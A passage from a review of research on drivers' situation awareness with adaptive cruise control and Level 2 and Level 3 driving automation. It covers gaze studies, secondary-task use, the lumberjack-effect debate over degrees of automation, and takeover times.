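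Other experiments with ACC were less favourable. Funke and colleagues (2007) had 28 people in each group watch for pedestrians walking into the road. Drivers with ACC detected an average of 33.6 out of 56, compared with 31.3 for manual drivers. Brook-Carter and colleagues (2002) found no significant difference in SAGAT answers among 32 drivers. When Kassner and colleagues (2011) tested memory for four traffic signs, 14 of 15 manual drivers remembered at least one, compared with 10 of 15 drivers with ACC. The large gap in Ma and Kaber's small study is therefore probably not typical.

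The contrast is clearer when the car also steers. Davis and colleagues (2008) put 12 people in a real military vehicle that could follow a convoy by itself. The participants had to find as many objects as they could, such as barrels, cones and rubbish bins, and report what and where each one was. They found 47% of the objects when the vehicle drove and 39% when they drove. In a similar study by McDowell and colleagues (2008), 11 convoy drivers who saw the outside world only on screens looked for green silhouettes beside the road. They took an average of 5.75 seconds to detect one under automation and 7.45 seconds when driving. They were also more accurate under automation on a measure that accounts for false alarms, so they weren't just responding more readily.

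In a simulator study by Barnard and Lai (2010), sheep and police cars appeared suddenly at the roadside while drivers carried out visual tasks. On average, 63% of six drivers spotted them under highly automated driving (HAD), compared with 77% in manual driving. This is weak evidence by itself, because with six people the difference is less than one driver. But gaze recordings from 12 drivers in the same study suggest that drivers noticed less under HAD because they didn't have to keep looking up to steer. The tasks were the same in both modes, but drivers reading a map looked at the centre of the road 20% of the time under HAD and 47% of the time when driving manually. Drivers watching a video looked there 40% of the time under HAD and 62% when driving manually.

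De Winter and colleagues use "super situation awareness" to describe a driver who uses the freed attention to watch the surroundings and so knows more about them than a manual driver would. The convoy studies show that this is possible, at least for spotting objects, but not that drivers also understood the situation better. A driver could report every barrel beside the road and still not realise that the car had failed to detect a queue ahead.

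In both sets of experiments, the researchers decided what drivers should pay attention to. Ordinary drivers are not told to count barrels and, at Level 2, are not supposed to read a map. To know whether automation improves or reduces awareness in everyday driving, researchers have to find out what drivers do when they choose for themselves what to pay attention to.

### Where drivers look at Level 2

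Vasta and Biondi pooled 37 gaze results from 17 samples of drivers, six of them on real roads. They also pooled 13 results on non-driving tasks from ten samples, seven of them on real roads. In the table below, a negative number means drivers gave less attention to driving at Level 2 than in manual driving, because they either looked away more or did more of something else.

| Level 2 compared with manual driving | Estimate | 95% interval |
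|---|---|---|
| All gaze measures | −0.513 | −0.733 to −0.294 |
| Gaze at the road and mirrors | −0.620 | −1.078 to −0.162 |
| Gaze at the instrument panel | −0.655 | −0.874 to −0.436 |
| Other gaze away from the road | −0.395 | −0.626 to −0.164 |
| Non-driving tasks, all studies | −0.281 | −0.513 to −0.050 |
| Non-driving tasks, simulators | −0.756 | −1.034 to −0.479 |
| Non-driving tasks, real roads | −0.109 | −0.288 to 0.071 |

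The overall estimate for gaze is a shift of about half a standard deviation. If manual drivers looked away from the road 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, a shift of this size would raise the average to about 24%, or roughly two and a half more minutes of looking away per hour.

This is the meta-analysis's most robust result on attention. It shows no sign of publication bias (Kendall's tau = 0.099), which did affect the workload results. Simulator and road studies did not differ significantly, but six road samples are too few to rule out a difference. The shift was somewhat larger in samples with fewer women, but comparing samples can't show whether the men in them looked away more than the women did.

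Results varied between studies much more than chance would produce. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues (2012), drivers looked at the road 72% of the time when driving manually and 53% of the time when the car drove. Gonçalves and colleagues (2020) found no difference in how often 29 simulator drivers looked at the centre of the road, and Mueller and colleagues (2022) found no difference in the glance patterns of 20 drivers on real roads.

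Part of the effect also depends on what counts as looking away. Vasta and Biondi classed the instrument panel as irrelevant to driving, but in a Level 2 car the panel is usually where the driver checks whether the system is on, so glances at it may be part of supervising the car. The researchers partly dealt with this by analysing the panel separately, and drivers still looked less at the road and more at other places. However, the "other" category includes the spread of gaze, an ambiguous sign of inattention.

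In a simulator experiment by He and colleagues (2022), people driving at Level 2 spent longer than manual drivers looking both at cues to what the traffic was about to do and at a non-driving task. Whether their awareness improved overall depends on which they were looking at when something important happened.

### Why gaze is only indirect evidence of awareness

A driver can look at a hazard without understanding it or being ready to act. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, measured looking and responding separately. Their 48 participants drove through a simulated town four times, twice manually and twice with a Level 2 system that let them take their hands off the wheel. Each drive included six possible hazards. Three became real, such as a pedestrian who walked into the road, and three did not, such as a pedestrian who stopped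 at the kerb. The experimenters had told participants that the system could not detect any hazards.

In five of the six events, drivers first looked at the pedestrian or oncoming car at about the same time whether the automation was on or off. In the sixth, a pedestrian on the left stopped at the kerb, and drivers looked at them about half a second sooner with the automation on. By this measure, automation did no harm and may have helped slightly.

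Level 2 drivers responded later than manual drivers. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, manual drivers braked or steered on average 0.58 seconds before the event became a real hazard, while Level 2 drivers did so 0.39 seconds after. Level 2 drivers also responded about a second later to the oncoming car and about 0.6 seconds later to a pedestrian from the right. They were less likely to react at all to the pedestrians who stopped at the kerb.

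Level 2 drivers may have perceived the pedestrian but been slower to foresee that the pedestrian would step out. In Endsley's three levels, this would be a failure of projection rather than perception. But the drivers may also have understood the danger just as well and chosen to wait, since they had been told to keep the automation on as much as possible and touching the brake switched it off. Their hands and feet may also have been further from the controls. The experiment shows that drivers who look equally early may not respond equally early, but it can't show why.

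Lee and colleagues also describe a 40-minute simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers' understanding did seem to deteriorate. Drivers pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard. Overall performance was similar in Level 2 and manual driving, but as the drive went on, Level 2 drivers became more likely to press the button for harmless events, and their ability to tell hazardous events from harmless ones declined more than that of manual drivers. A camera recording only whether their eyes were on the road could miss this decline.

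Drivers' reports of their own awareness are even harder to interpret. In the interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla owners said they were more aware of their surroundings with Autopilot than when driving manually, and considered this one of its main advantages. They reported looking around more with Autopilot and looking at the road ahead more with FSD Beta. This is consistent with the gaze studies, and some of these owners may well have used their spare attention as the convoy drivers did. But people can't report what they failed to notice, and the interviewers warned that fatigue and overreliance may reduce awareness even in drivers who feel it has improved.

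A survey of owners, *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, has the same limitation. Respondents said they monitored the car's performance most of the time and rarely watched videos, slept or texted. Yet they reported doing more of some secondary activities when the automation was on. Both could be true, since a driver who checks the road regularly may do something else between checks.

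### What drivers do when they are free to choose

Early studies of highly automated driving (HAD) suggested that drivers readily find other things to do. In Carsten and colleagues' experiment, drivers used a DVD player 32.5% of the time under HAD, 4% with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and 2.6% when driving manually. They read magazines only under HAD. On a test track, Llaneras and colleagues (2013) observed 12 people in an automated car for one and a half to two hours. Ten reached into the back of the car, eight ate, and six texted or wrote emails. Only one or two of the 12 did any of these things during a shorter drive with ACC. In Omae and colleagues' test-track study, some participants leaned out of the window and later said they had been bored.

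Adaptive cruise control (ACC) has much less consistent effects, presumably because the driver still has to steer. In the European field trial euroFOT, analysts found from video of 416 driving events that secondary tasks were about three times as likely with ACC as without it. But in an American trial with 66 drivers, people did secondary tasks 19% of the time whether ACC was on or off.

For Level 2, the pooled estimate of −0.281 suggests a small increase in non-driving tasks, but it averages a large effect in simulators with a small, non-significant one on roads. Only three samples came from simulators, and their results varied widely. The data also showed signs of publication bias (Kendall's tau = 0.564). The pooled estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much more drivers will engage in non-driving tasks in a real Level 2 car.

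Larger effects make sense in simulators, where a crash can't injure anyone and a participant who finds a video player beside the seat may assume the researchers want them to use it. But some road studies probably understate the effect, because a person who would text when alone may not do so with a researcher in the passenger seat.

### Everyday driving over weeks and months

Naturalistic studies avoid some of these problems by using in-car cameras to record people's normal driving. Their results are mixed. Dunn and colleagues (2021) analysed one group of 30 drivers and another of 120. According to Vasta and Biondi's summary, drivers in the group of 30 looked away from the road more and did more visual and manual tasks at Level 2, but neither measure differed between the modes in the group of 120.

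Noble and colleagues (2021) recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With Level 2 on, the drivers looked away more often and for longer in total, and their longest glances were longer, although their average glance was not. The longest glances matter because a car at 108 km/h covers 60 metres in two seconds, the most that American guidelines allow for a single glance at an in-car device. The drivers were no more likely to do non-driving tasks overall, but were more likely to browse on a phone. Reagan and colleagues (2021), who followed ten drivers for four weeks, also found no overall difference in non-driving tasks.

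Such comparisons can mislead because drivers choose when to switch the system on. They tend to use it on quiet, easy stretches, where they might have picked up a phone anyway. In heavy traffic or snow, they take over and put the phone away. Automation would then appear to cause distraction even if it didn't.

To separate these explanations, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, lent Level 2 cars from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan to 30 commuters who had never used such a system, for six to eight weeks. The commuters were to use the automation on the motorway whenever they felt comfortable, except on one randomly chosen day each week, when they had to drive manually. The researchers then examined 297 hours of video. To avoid bias, the people coding the drivers' behaviour first watched with the automation's status on the screen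 taped over.

On days when automation was available, drivers did fewer secondary tasks and texted less when they chose to drive manually than when the automation was on. But on days without automation, they did about as many secondary tasks as with it, and texting did not differ significantly. Only listening to the radio was more common with automation than in both kinds of manual driving. The drivers were also less likely to use automation when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder, which supports the idea that they chose manual driving in conditions where they would have avoided distractions anyway.

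The comparison with the automation-free days is the better test of what automation causes. If anything, it should make automation look worse than it is, because people used automation mostly on easier stretches, while the automation-free days included both easy and difficult ones. Even so, the researchers found no significant increase in total secondary tasks, though with 30 drivers they could have missed a modest one. The participants also knew about the cameras, and the researchers recorded what people were doing but did not measure their gaze.

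Vasta and Biondi describe this study confusingly. They list a third condition, "naturalistic driving", in which people could choose whether to use automation, and report that drivers did fewer non-driving tasks in it. In the original study, that condition covered only the stretches that drivers chose to drive manually on days when automation was available. The result therefore doesn't mean that giving people a choice makes them less distracted. The same distinction explains the meta-analysis's conflicting accounts of fatigue. Signs of fatigue were more common with automation than during those chosen manual stretches, but no more common than on the days without automation.

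### How experience changes attention

Drivers may watch a Level 2 system closely at first because it is new, but two road studies suggest that this caution fades. Naujoks and colleagues (2016) found no overall difference in manual non-driving tasks among 32 drivers, but those with Level 2 experience did more of them when the automation was on. Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2018) gave 23 drivers an extra task on a tablet, and the experienced users spent more time looking at it at Level 2. Neither result proves that experience was the cause, because people who buy such a car and use it regularly may have been more willing from the start to look away.

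Dunn and colleagues proposed that drivers first learn what the system can do, while behaving much as usual, and later become comfortable enough to divert their attention. Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody had demonstrated this sequence within a single study, and their own data support only part of it. Drivers handled their phones more as the weeks went by, but the increase was similar with and without automation, so they may have been getting used to an unfamiliar car or to the cameras. Texting was also unusually rare in the first week, which alone could account for its later rise.

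Warnings from the system became more frequent over the weeks, and some drivers came to see them as a nuisance to silence with a light touch on the wheel. Cooper and colleagues interpret this as a more relaxed way of supervising the car. However, 29 of the 30 drivers had cars that checked for pressure on the steering wheel, and only the one Cadillac checked the driver's eyes. The increase in warnings therefore mostly meant that drivers were holding the wheel less, not necessarily that they were watching the road less.

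Other road trials more strongly support the idea that attention fades. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, describe two four-week trials by Reagan and colleagues, published in 2021 and 2025. The odds of distraction and of hands-off driving with Level 2 engaged rose from week to week. The cars had 2017 systems, and newer systems often monitor drivers differently.

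Nkusi and colleagues studied repeated use under more controlled conditions. Forty-five people, mostly young men, drove home through a simulated city five times over about two weeks, for 25 minutes each time. A tablet with a quiz and videos was within reach, but the car warned drivers who looked away for five seconds straight or for a total of ten seconds in any half-minute. For the first 22 drivers, the system worked perfectly until it failed near the end of the last drive. Their trust, measured before each drive, rose over the sessions. They kept looking away from the road around 20% of the time, but by the fourth drive they checked the instrument panel less. Their glances away from the road also seemed to get longer, though the researchers did not test this change statistically.

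In every drive, the other 23 drivers met situations the system could not handle, such as certain junctions or heavy rain, and had to take over after a warning. They trusted the system less, looked at the instrument panel more, and reacted sooner to the failure on the last day. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that drivers' behaviour depends more on what happens during use than on how much they use the system. This is plausible, since a driver who has had to take over five times that day has a reason to keep checking the system.

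But the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart, and the second group already trusted the system less before the first drive, when nobody had experienced its limits. The requests to take over also appeared on the instrument panel, so drivers may have made some of the additional glances there to read the messages. Nkusi and colleagues count those glances as good monitoring, whereas Vasta and Biondi count glances at the panel as attention lost from driving.

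### Awareness when the driver may look away

At Level 3, the driver is allowed to stop watching the road, so low awareness while the car drives is not a failure on their part. The important question is how much of the situation they can grasp once the car signals them to take over. The systematic review *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025) examined 34 experiments on this question and identified 23 factors that influence awareness. It groups them under the system and its task, the traffic situation, the individual driver and the non-driving task.

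The review presents a framework instead of pooling the experiments into a single effect. An average would be hard to apply to any particular driver because there are so many influences. Someone listening to the radio on an empty motorway and someone typing an email in dense traffic may both be using Level 3 automation correctly, but they will have very different amounts to catch up on when the car signals them to take over.

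## Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

A driver who has lost track of the road is in danger when the automation meets a situation it can't handle. Many researchers expect drivers to recover less well from such failures the more of the task the automation has been doing. The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey (2014) of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two amounts of automation. They concluded that people with more automation performed better while it worked and worse after it failed. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, calls this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree stands, the harder it falls.

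None of the 18 experiments involved driving a car. Most came from aviation and process control. Participants managed air traffic, planned routes for drones, dealt with in-flight icing or corrected faults in a simulated spacecraft. The task closest to driving was navigation with advice from an expert system. The results therefore apply to drivers only by analogy, and how strong the analogy is depends on how the researchers defined more automation and failure.

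### Four stages of automation

Onnasch and colleagues used a scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had published in 2000. It divides a task into four stages, and a designer can automate each of them to a different extent. In a car they might look like this:

1. *Information acquisition.* The car picks out a pedestrian on a night-vision display.
2. *Information analysis.* The car works out that it is closing on a van too quickly, and sounds a warning.
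3. *Action selection.* The car decides to brake, or advises the driver to.
4. *Action implementation.* The car applies the brakes.

Each stage also has levels of automation. At the third stage, a low-level system offers several options, a higher-level one picks an option and carries it out unless the person objects, and the highest-level one acts without asking.

The degree of automation (DOA) combines stages and levels into one ranking. A higher level counts as more automation, and so does a later stage, because systems that choose actions usually gather and analyse the information too. Manual work always ranks lowest. Some pairs of systems have no clear order, such as one that analyses everything but only informs and another that analyses little but acts. None of the 18 experiments included such a pair. The ranking gives only the order of systems, not how much more automated one is than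 another.

### What the 18 experiments found

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues could not pool standardised changes. Instead, they ranked the conditions in each experiment by their results, giving tied ranks to conditions that did not differ statistically significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1.

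Suppose an experimenter tests four driving aids and measures how quickly people brake when each one fails. The average times, from the least automated aid to the most, are 1.0, 1.6, 1.4 and 2.2 seconds. In five of the six possible pairs, the more automated aid goes with slower braking, and in the other pair (1.6 and 1.4) it goes with faster braking. Tau for automation and braking performance is therefore (1 − 5) / 6 = −0.67. It would still be −0.67 if the slowest time were 12 seconds, because tau depends only on the order of the results.

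Averaging the values across experiments gave these results, where a positive number means that the measure rose with more automation:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Published p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | .291 | .042 |
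| Workload ratings | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The firmest result is that more automation helps in routine use. Twelve of the 16 experiments found this benefit, three found no difference and one found the opposite. The evidence on recovery is thinner. Of the nine experiments on recovery, five found that people with more automation did worse after it broke down, and four found no difference or a slight advantage. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Workload fell in six, did not change in four and rose in two.

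The p values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the values to about .06 for recovery and .10 for situation awareness. The p value for workload seems to be a mistake, because the published test statistic of −1.284 with 12 experiments gives a one-tailed p of about .11, not .056. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence that more automation lowers workload.

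On the other hand, the method may have missed real effects. An experiment too small to detect a difference was scored as zero even if its averages pointed in the predicted direction, and every experiment counted equally regardless of size.

Another problem with the situation awareness result is that Onnasch and colleagues counted certain errors, such as following bad advice from the automation, as lost awareness. They also included direct tests such as the freeze method (SAGAT), but counting errors this way risks the same circular reasoning as inferring poor awareness from slow braking. Wickens later called the awareness effect weak and noted that its correlation with poor recovery does not show that one causes the other.

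### The boundary between informing and acting

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. In six experiments that compared automation that only informed people with automation that chose actions for them, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for recovery. They proposed a critical boundary between the second and third stages, where automation starts choosing actions. People remember what they produce better than what they receive, so someone who chooses each action should know the state of the system better when the automation stops.

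The −.90 is probably less decisive than it looks, because the values for individual experiments suggest that only two of the six measured recovery, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both. The researchers identified the boundary after seeing the main results, so it is better to treat the boundary as a hypothesis than as a finding.

A robot-arm experiment that Wickens describes offers some separate support. Participants guided a simulated space-station arm past obstacles using three camera views. They worked by hand, with an orange line marking the recommended path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They had several hours of practice and six trials in which the guidance was correct. On the seventh, wrong coordinates sent the path into a table, and the proximity warning failed too. The autopilot had given the best speed and accuracy until then, but its users coped worst with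 the error. The line on its own had improved normal performance and did very little harm when it was wrong.

In cars, the boundary between informing the driver and acting for them falls lower than the SAE levels might suggest. A collision warning only informs the driver, but adaptive cruise control (ACC) already crosses the boundary because it chooses and carries out changes of speed. Partial automation (Level 2) also chooses and carries out steering. Conditional automation (Level 3) automates the same stages as Level 2, but it gathers and analyzes information fully enough that the driver doesn't need to watch.

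In the driving experiments, ACC has had less consistent effects on attention than Level 2, probably because the driver still steers. This suggests that crossing the boundary isn't all that matters, since ACC would then cause most of the harm and automatic steering would add little. The boundary also can't explain any difference between Level 2 and Level 3, which are on the same side of it.

Other differences limit how far the results transfer:

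- The recovery results come from complete breakdowns, after which people did the task by hand. This resembles a car that switches itself off more than a Level 2 car that drives steadily towards a stopped vehicle, where the driver must first realise that anything is wrong.
- Most participants were students with a few hours' training, whereas many drivers have years of manual practice to fall back on.
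- Drivers may have only two or three seconds to use that practice.

Some of these differences suggest that the trade-off is stronger in cars and others that it is weaker, so the meta-analysis can't show which is true. Wickens gives takeover time in self-driving cars as an example of more automation making failures harder to handle, but his two experiments concern robot arms and air traffic control.

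### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear power plants, doubt that the trade-off holds for trained people doing realistic work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. One of the four found that professional pilots performed better with more automation, one found that military personnel performed worse, and the other two found no difference. Only one of the four tested recovery from a breakdown, with air traffic controllers, and its tau was 0. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about whether experts recover worse with more automation.

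Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, added two experiments from 2002 with computerised operating procedures, which guide operators through a task and can carry out some steps automatically. In the first, at a French simulator, participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures (p < .014). Automation had no effect on their handling of failures, their situation awareness or their workload. However, judging from the published statistics, there were only six participants. They worked alone rather than in crews and did not have to use the automated procedures. Most were engineers, although a later table in the same presentation describes them as licensed operators.

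Jamieson and Skraaning also described an exploratory study from 2009, in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Operators had to help when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop, and experts examined 17 probable cases. They did not find the decline in performance they had expected from so much automation. But the study had no condition with less automation, so it could not show how the same crews would have done with more control.

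The dispute came to centre on the second procedure experiment. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested eight crews of licensed operators in a full-scale control-room simulator in Norway. Every crew used four degrees of procedure automation, the lowest being manual, with a different version of the scenario each time.

The scenario began with a routine test of the system that releases excess pressure from the reactor. One relief valve stuck open. Later, a fault elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown triggered the system again. Each time, the crew had to close a separate block valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant. The automated procedure could not continue past the stuck valve because it required every valve to have closed.

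With more automation, crews did not respond more slowly or perform worse, and their workload did not change. Their measured situation awareness rose, contrary to what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

### The replies

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), argued that the experiment had not tested their claim, because a valve in the plant had failed, not the automation. A system that helps people manage faults might well improve their performance if it keeps working. In a car, the equivalent would be a tyre bursting while the automation works normally. The objection is strong but incomplete, since the procedure did stop and leave the crew to find a way forward. The experiment is therefore somewhat informative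 about a Level 3 takeover request, but much less so about a Level 2 car that makes a mistake without warning.

The measure of situation awareness was also unusual. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that knowing which valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open. An operator could also have worked out which readings mattered after the emergency was over. The rise in awareness is therefore poor evidence that automation helped crews follow events as they happened.

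By contrast, the operators themselves reported worse cooperation with the system as automation increased, and more difficulty of the kind that being out of the loop would cause. Wickens and colleagues complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had played this down, and the statistics support the complaint. Differences between the four conditions accounted for 41% of the relevant variation in the cooperation ratings and 20% in the out-of-the-loop ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning reported 30% for situation awareness, but that figure comes from a test for a steady upward trend. The overall comparison of the four conditions was borderline (p = .05), and its test statistic implies about 11%. Operators can misjudge their own performance, particularly with an unfamiliar system, but their ratings deserve at least as much weight as the awareness measure.

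Two further objections were that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged the missing measure in 2020, although their 2018 table had a zero for routine performance in the same experiment.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and stood by their conclusion. They reanalysed a larger dataset with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments. Automation again made no significant difference to response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70), and they put the statistical power at 94%. This largely answers the complaint about sample size, at least for effects as large as the one they assumed in the power calculation. But more data of the same kind cannot show what happens when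 the automation itself is wrong. They also objected that Wickens and colleagues were holding them to a stricter standard than the 2014 meta-analysis, which had accepted indirect measures of situation awareness. This fair criticism weakens the meta-analysis but does not strengthen the nuclear experiment.

The crews also faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios. Wickens argues that people cope worst with the first failure because they don't expect it. The crews still varied in whether and when they thought of the block valve, so they had not simply learned the answer. But by the second scenario they had good reason to expect a failure, unlike a driver whose car has driven the same commute for a year without one.

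Evidence from other realistic settings is mixed. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. studied a complex control environment and found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, both in normal operation and during disruption. Performance was also most consistent at the highest level of automation. Automation can therefore reduce workload outside simple laboratory tasks, even when conditions are difficult.

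A 2018 article by David Kaber prompted the first of Jamieson and Skraaning's criticisms. According to them, Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation had given inconsistent results, but argued that the levels were still useful and that researchers should not drop them without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful. They cited airlines that had given up rigid levels because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fit an ordered scale. They raised a similar doubt about the SAE levels, which leave out automatic emergency braking even though it too intervenes in controlling the car.

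In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) still recommended using levels of automation in the early stages of design, together with several newer methods. He also wanted the SAE levels to describe how drivers' performance, workload and situation awareness change at each level, in normal and abnormal conditions. That would make the levels more useful, but it requires driving data that neither the 2014 meta-analysis nor the nuclear experiments can provide.

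### What a rare failure costs

Even if the trade-off holds in cars, more automation doesn't necessarily mean more crashes. The harm from failures depends on how often they happen, how often people fail to recover, and how serious the result is. Suppose one system needs the driver to step in every 1,000 kilometres, and drivers fail to do so one time in 100, causing one crash every 100,000 kilometres. A more capable system needs help only every 20,000 kilometres, but its drivers fail one time in ten. It crashes once every 200,000 kilometres, half as often as the simpler system. If it needed help every 5,000 kilometres instead, it would crash twice as often as the simpler system.

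In practice, people come to rely on a system that rarely fails, so making failures rarer may also make drivers worse at handling them. Simulator results from Nkusi and colleagues tentatively support this, since drivers who had regularly encountered the system's limits reacted sooner when it failed.

Kaber argues that current systems deal with frequent, minor hazards and leave the driver with rare, complex and severe ones. The driver also gets less practice. If drivers lose the skill to handle moderate hazards faster than engineers learn to automate that task, safety could get worse for a time even as the technology improves. This argument is theoretical, and Kaber gave no estimate of how quickly drivers lose these skills.

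Onnasch and colleagues found no middle amount of automation that would give the designer of a fixed system the benefits without the drawbacks. They concluded that each increase in automation seems to add some risk when people have to take over. Where recovering from failures matters most, they advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. For a car, that means warnings instead of automatic steering, so buyers would lose much of what they want.

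Showing people the information the automation is working from may help them handle its failures without losing its benefits when it works. Wickens reports an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, it directed one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants also had a display of the aircraft's heights. They knew more about the traffic, handled the first failure much better, and did slightly better while the advice was sound. A similar display might help drivers, but they would have to look away from the road to study it, whereas controllers can study a screen as part of their job. A fixed design must also suit both alert and drowsy drivers, a limitation that varying the automation over time is meant to overcome.

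## How much awareness does a driver need to take back control?

The awareness a driver needs to take back control depends on what they must do next, so no awareness test score marks the point at which every driver is fit to take over. If a car hands back the steering on an empty, straight road, the driver needs to know little more than where the lane is. To swerve round a stopped lorry, the driver also needs to know whether the next lane is free and how fast the cars in it are approaching. How much of this the driver must know beforehand depends on the hazard, the time left to find out the rest, and whether the car gives a warning.

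### Minimum required attention

In *Minimum Required Attention* (2017), Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström propose a theory that counts drivers as attentive if they take in enough information to meet the demands of the traffic situation. Drivers who take in less are inattentive, whether or not they are also doing something else. Someone who retunes the radio on an empty motorway may therefore be attentive, while someone who turns across a cycle path without checking it is not, even if their eyes never left the road.

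In their theory, Kircher and Ahlström try to avoid hindsight by asking what the situation required of the driver before the outcome was known. People tend to judge a glance at a phone by what happened next, counting it as distraction only if the car in front braked.

At Level 2, a driver needs more awareness near anything the system handles badly, such as roadworks. At Level 3, the driver needs very little awareness while the car drives, but suddenly needs much more when it issues a takeover request.

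In practice, somebody has to specify what information drivers need in each situation, and drivers who don't know their system's limits can't tell when they need more. But drivers who do know the limits may adjust quite well. De Winter and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Kircher, Larsson and Hultgren (2014) in which 29 drivers faced several kinds of critical event. The drivers generally took over when the automation was likely to reach its limits and left it on when it was likely to handle the event.

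### What a few seconds allow

Two experiments in the 2014 review show how much the available time matters. In a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), the automation failed two seconds before a curve, and none of the five participants kept the car on the road. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned distracted simulator drivers five or seven seconds before they would reach a stationary object, and the drivers avoided it.

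Gold's drivers were travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres a second. Hard braking from that speed takes about 80 metres on a dry road, which gives these limits for a driver who only brakes:

| Time to the obstacle | Distance at 120 km/h | Latest moment to start braking hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 67 metres | Already too late to stop |
| 5 seconds | 167 metres | 2.6 seconds after the warning |
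| 7 seconds | 233 metres | 4.6 seconds after the warning |

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists Gold's average takeover times as 2.10 seconds with the five-second warning and 2.89 seconds with the seven-second warning. The average driver could therefore have started braking about half a second later with the five-second warning and 1.7 seconds later with the seven-second one. Drivers given five seconds were less likely to check their mirrors or look over their shoulders, and more likely to brake than to steer round the object. The two extra seconds gave drivers time to learn about the surrounding traffic.

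De Winter and colleagues concluded that almost all drivers crash if the automation fails and leaves them very little time to respond, and that almost all avoid a collision if they get a timely warning. This is broadly reasonable, but the two experiments are not a clean comparison. Flemisch tested only five people, and they had to steer through a curve, so the braking limits above don't apply. They also heard a warning sound at the moment of failure, so the experiments compare a late warning with an early one rather than a warning with none.

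A warning does not always prevent a crash. In a simulator experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, 48 distracted drivers heard a tone before they had to take over, and seven of them collided. Five collided in the same situation when driving manually, so the situation itself was part of the difficulty.

A German project report on people who drive for work, *Aufgabeneinflüsse auf die Übernahme aus hochautomatisierter Fahrt* (Kusch and Frank, 2023), describes a test-track experiment on takeovers with and without a warning. Nineteen people planned delivery routes on a screen while the car drove, and 18 had no task. When a sound gave them ten seconds to take over in a non-critical situation, both groups did so in time. When they had to notice a gradual visual change themselves, those with the task were two and a half times as likely to take over too late. Some never reacted, because they hadn't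 noticed that anything was wrong.

The type of hazard matters even for the same driver. Nilsson (1995) tested ten simulator drivers with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and ten without it. Four of the ACC drivers and one of the manual drivers crashed into a stationary queue, which the ACC had not detected. The difference was not statistically significant in such small groups. The same ACC drivers avoided a crash when another vehicle pulled out and when the vehicle ahead braked hard, and braked slightly sooner than the manual drivers. In those two events something visibly changed or a warning sounded, whereas in the queue event the drivers had to realise that their own car was failing to slow down.

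### How long drivers take to intervene

The largest synthesis of takeover times is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). It measured the time from a takeover request or a critical event to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of 520 average times, from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, was 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels 91 metres in that time.

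Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than these averages do. The longest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down for 60 seconds, so participants had no reason to hurry. In another experiment, participants had to brake as soon as they saw a red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds.

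Zhang and colleagues then compared conditions within the same experiments, which is the best way to isolate the effect of one factor:

| Comparison | Average difference in takeover time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long rather than short time available | +1.35 seconds | Significant |
| Holding a device | +1.33 seconds | Significant |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 second | Significant |
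| Takeover request rather than none | −0.58 seconds | Significant |
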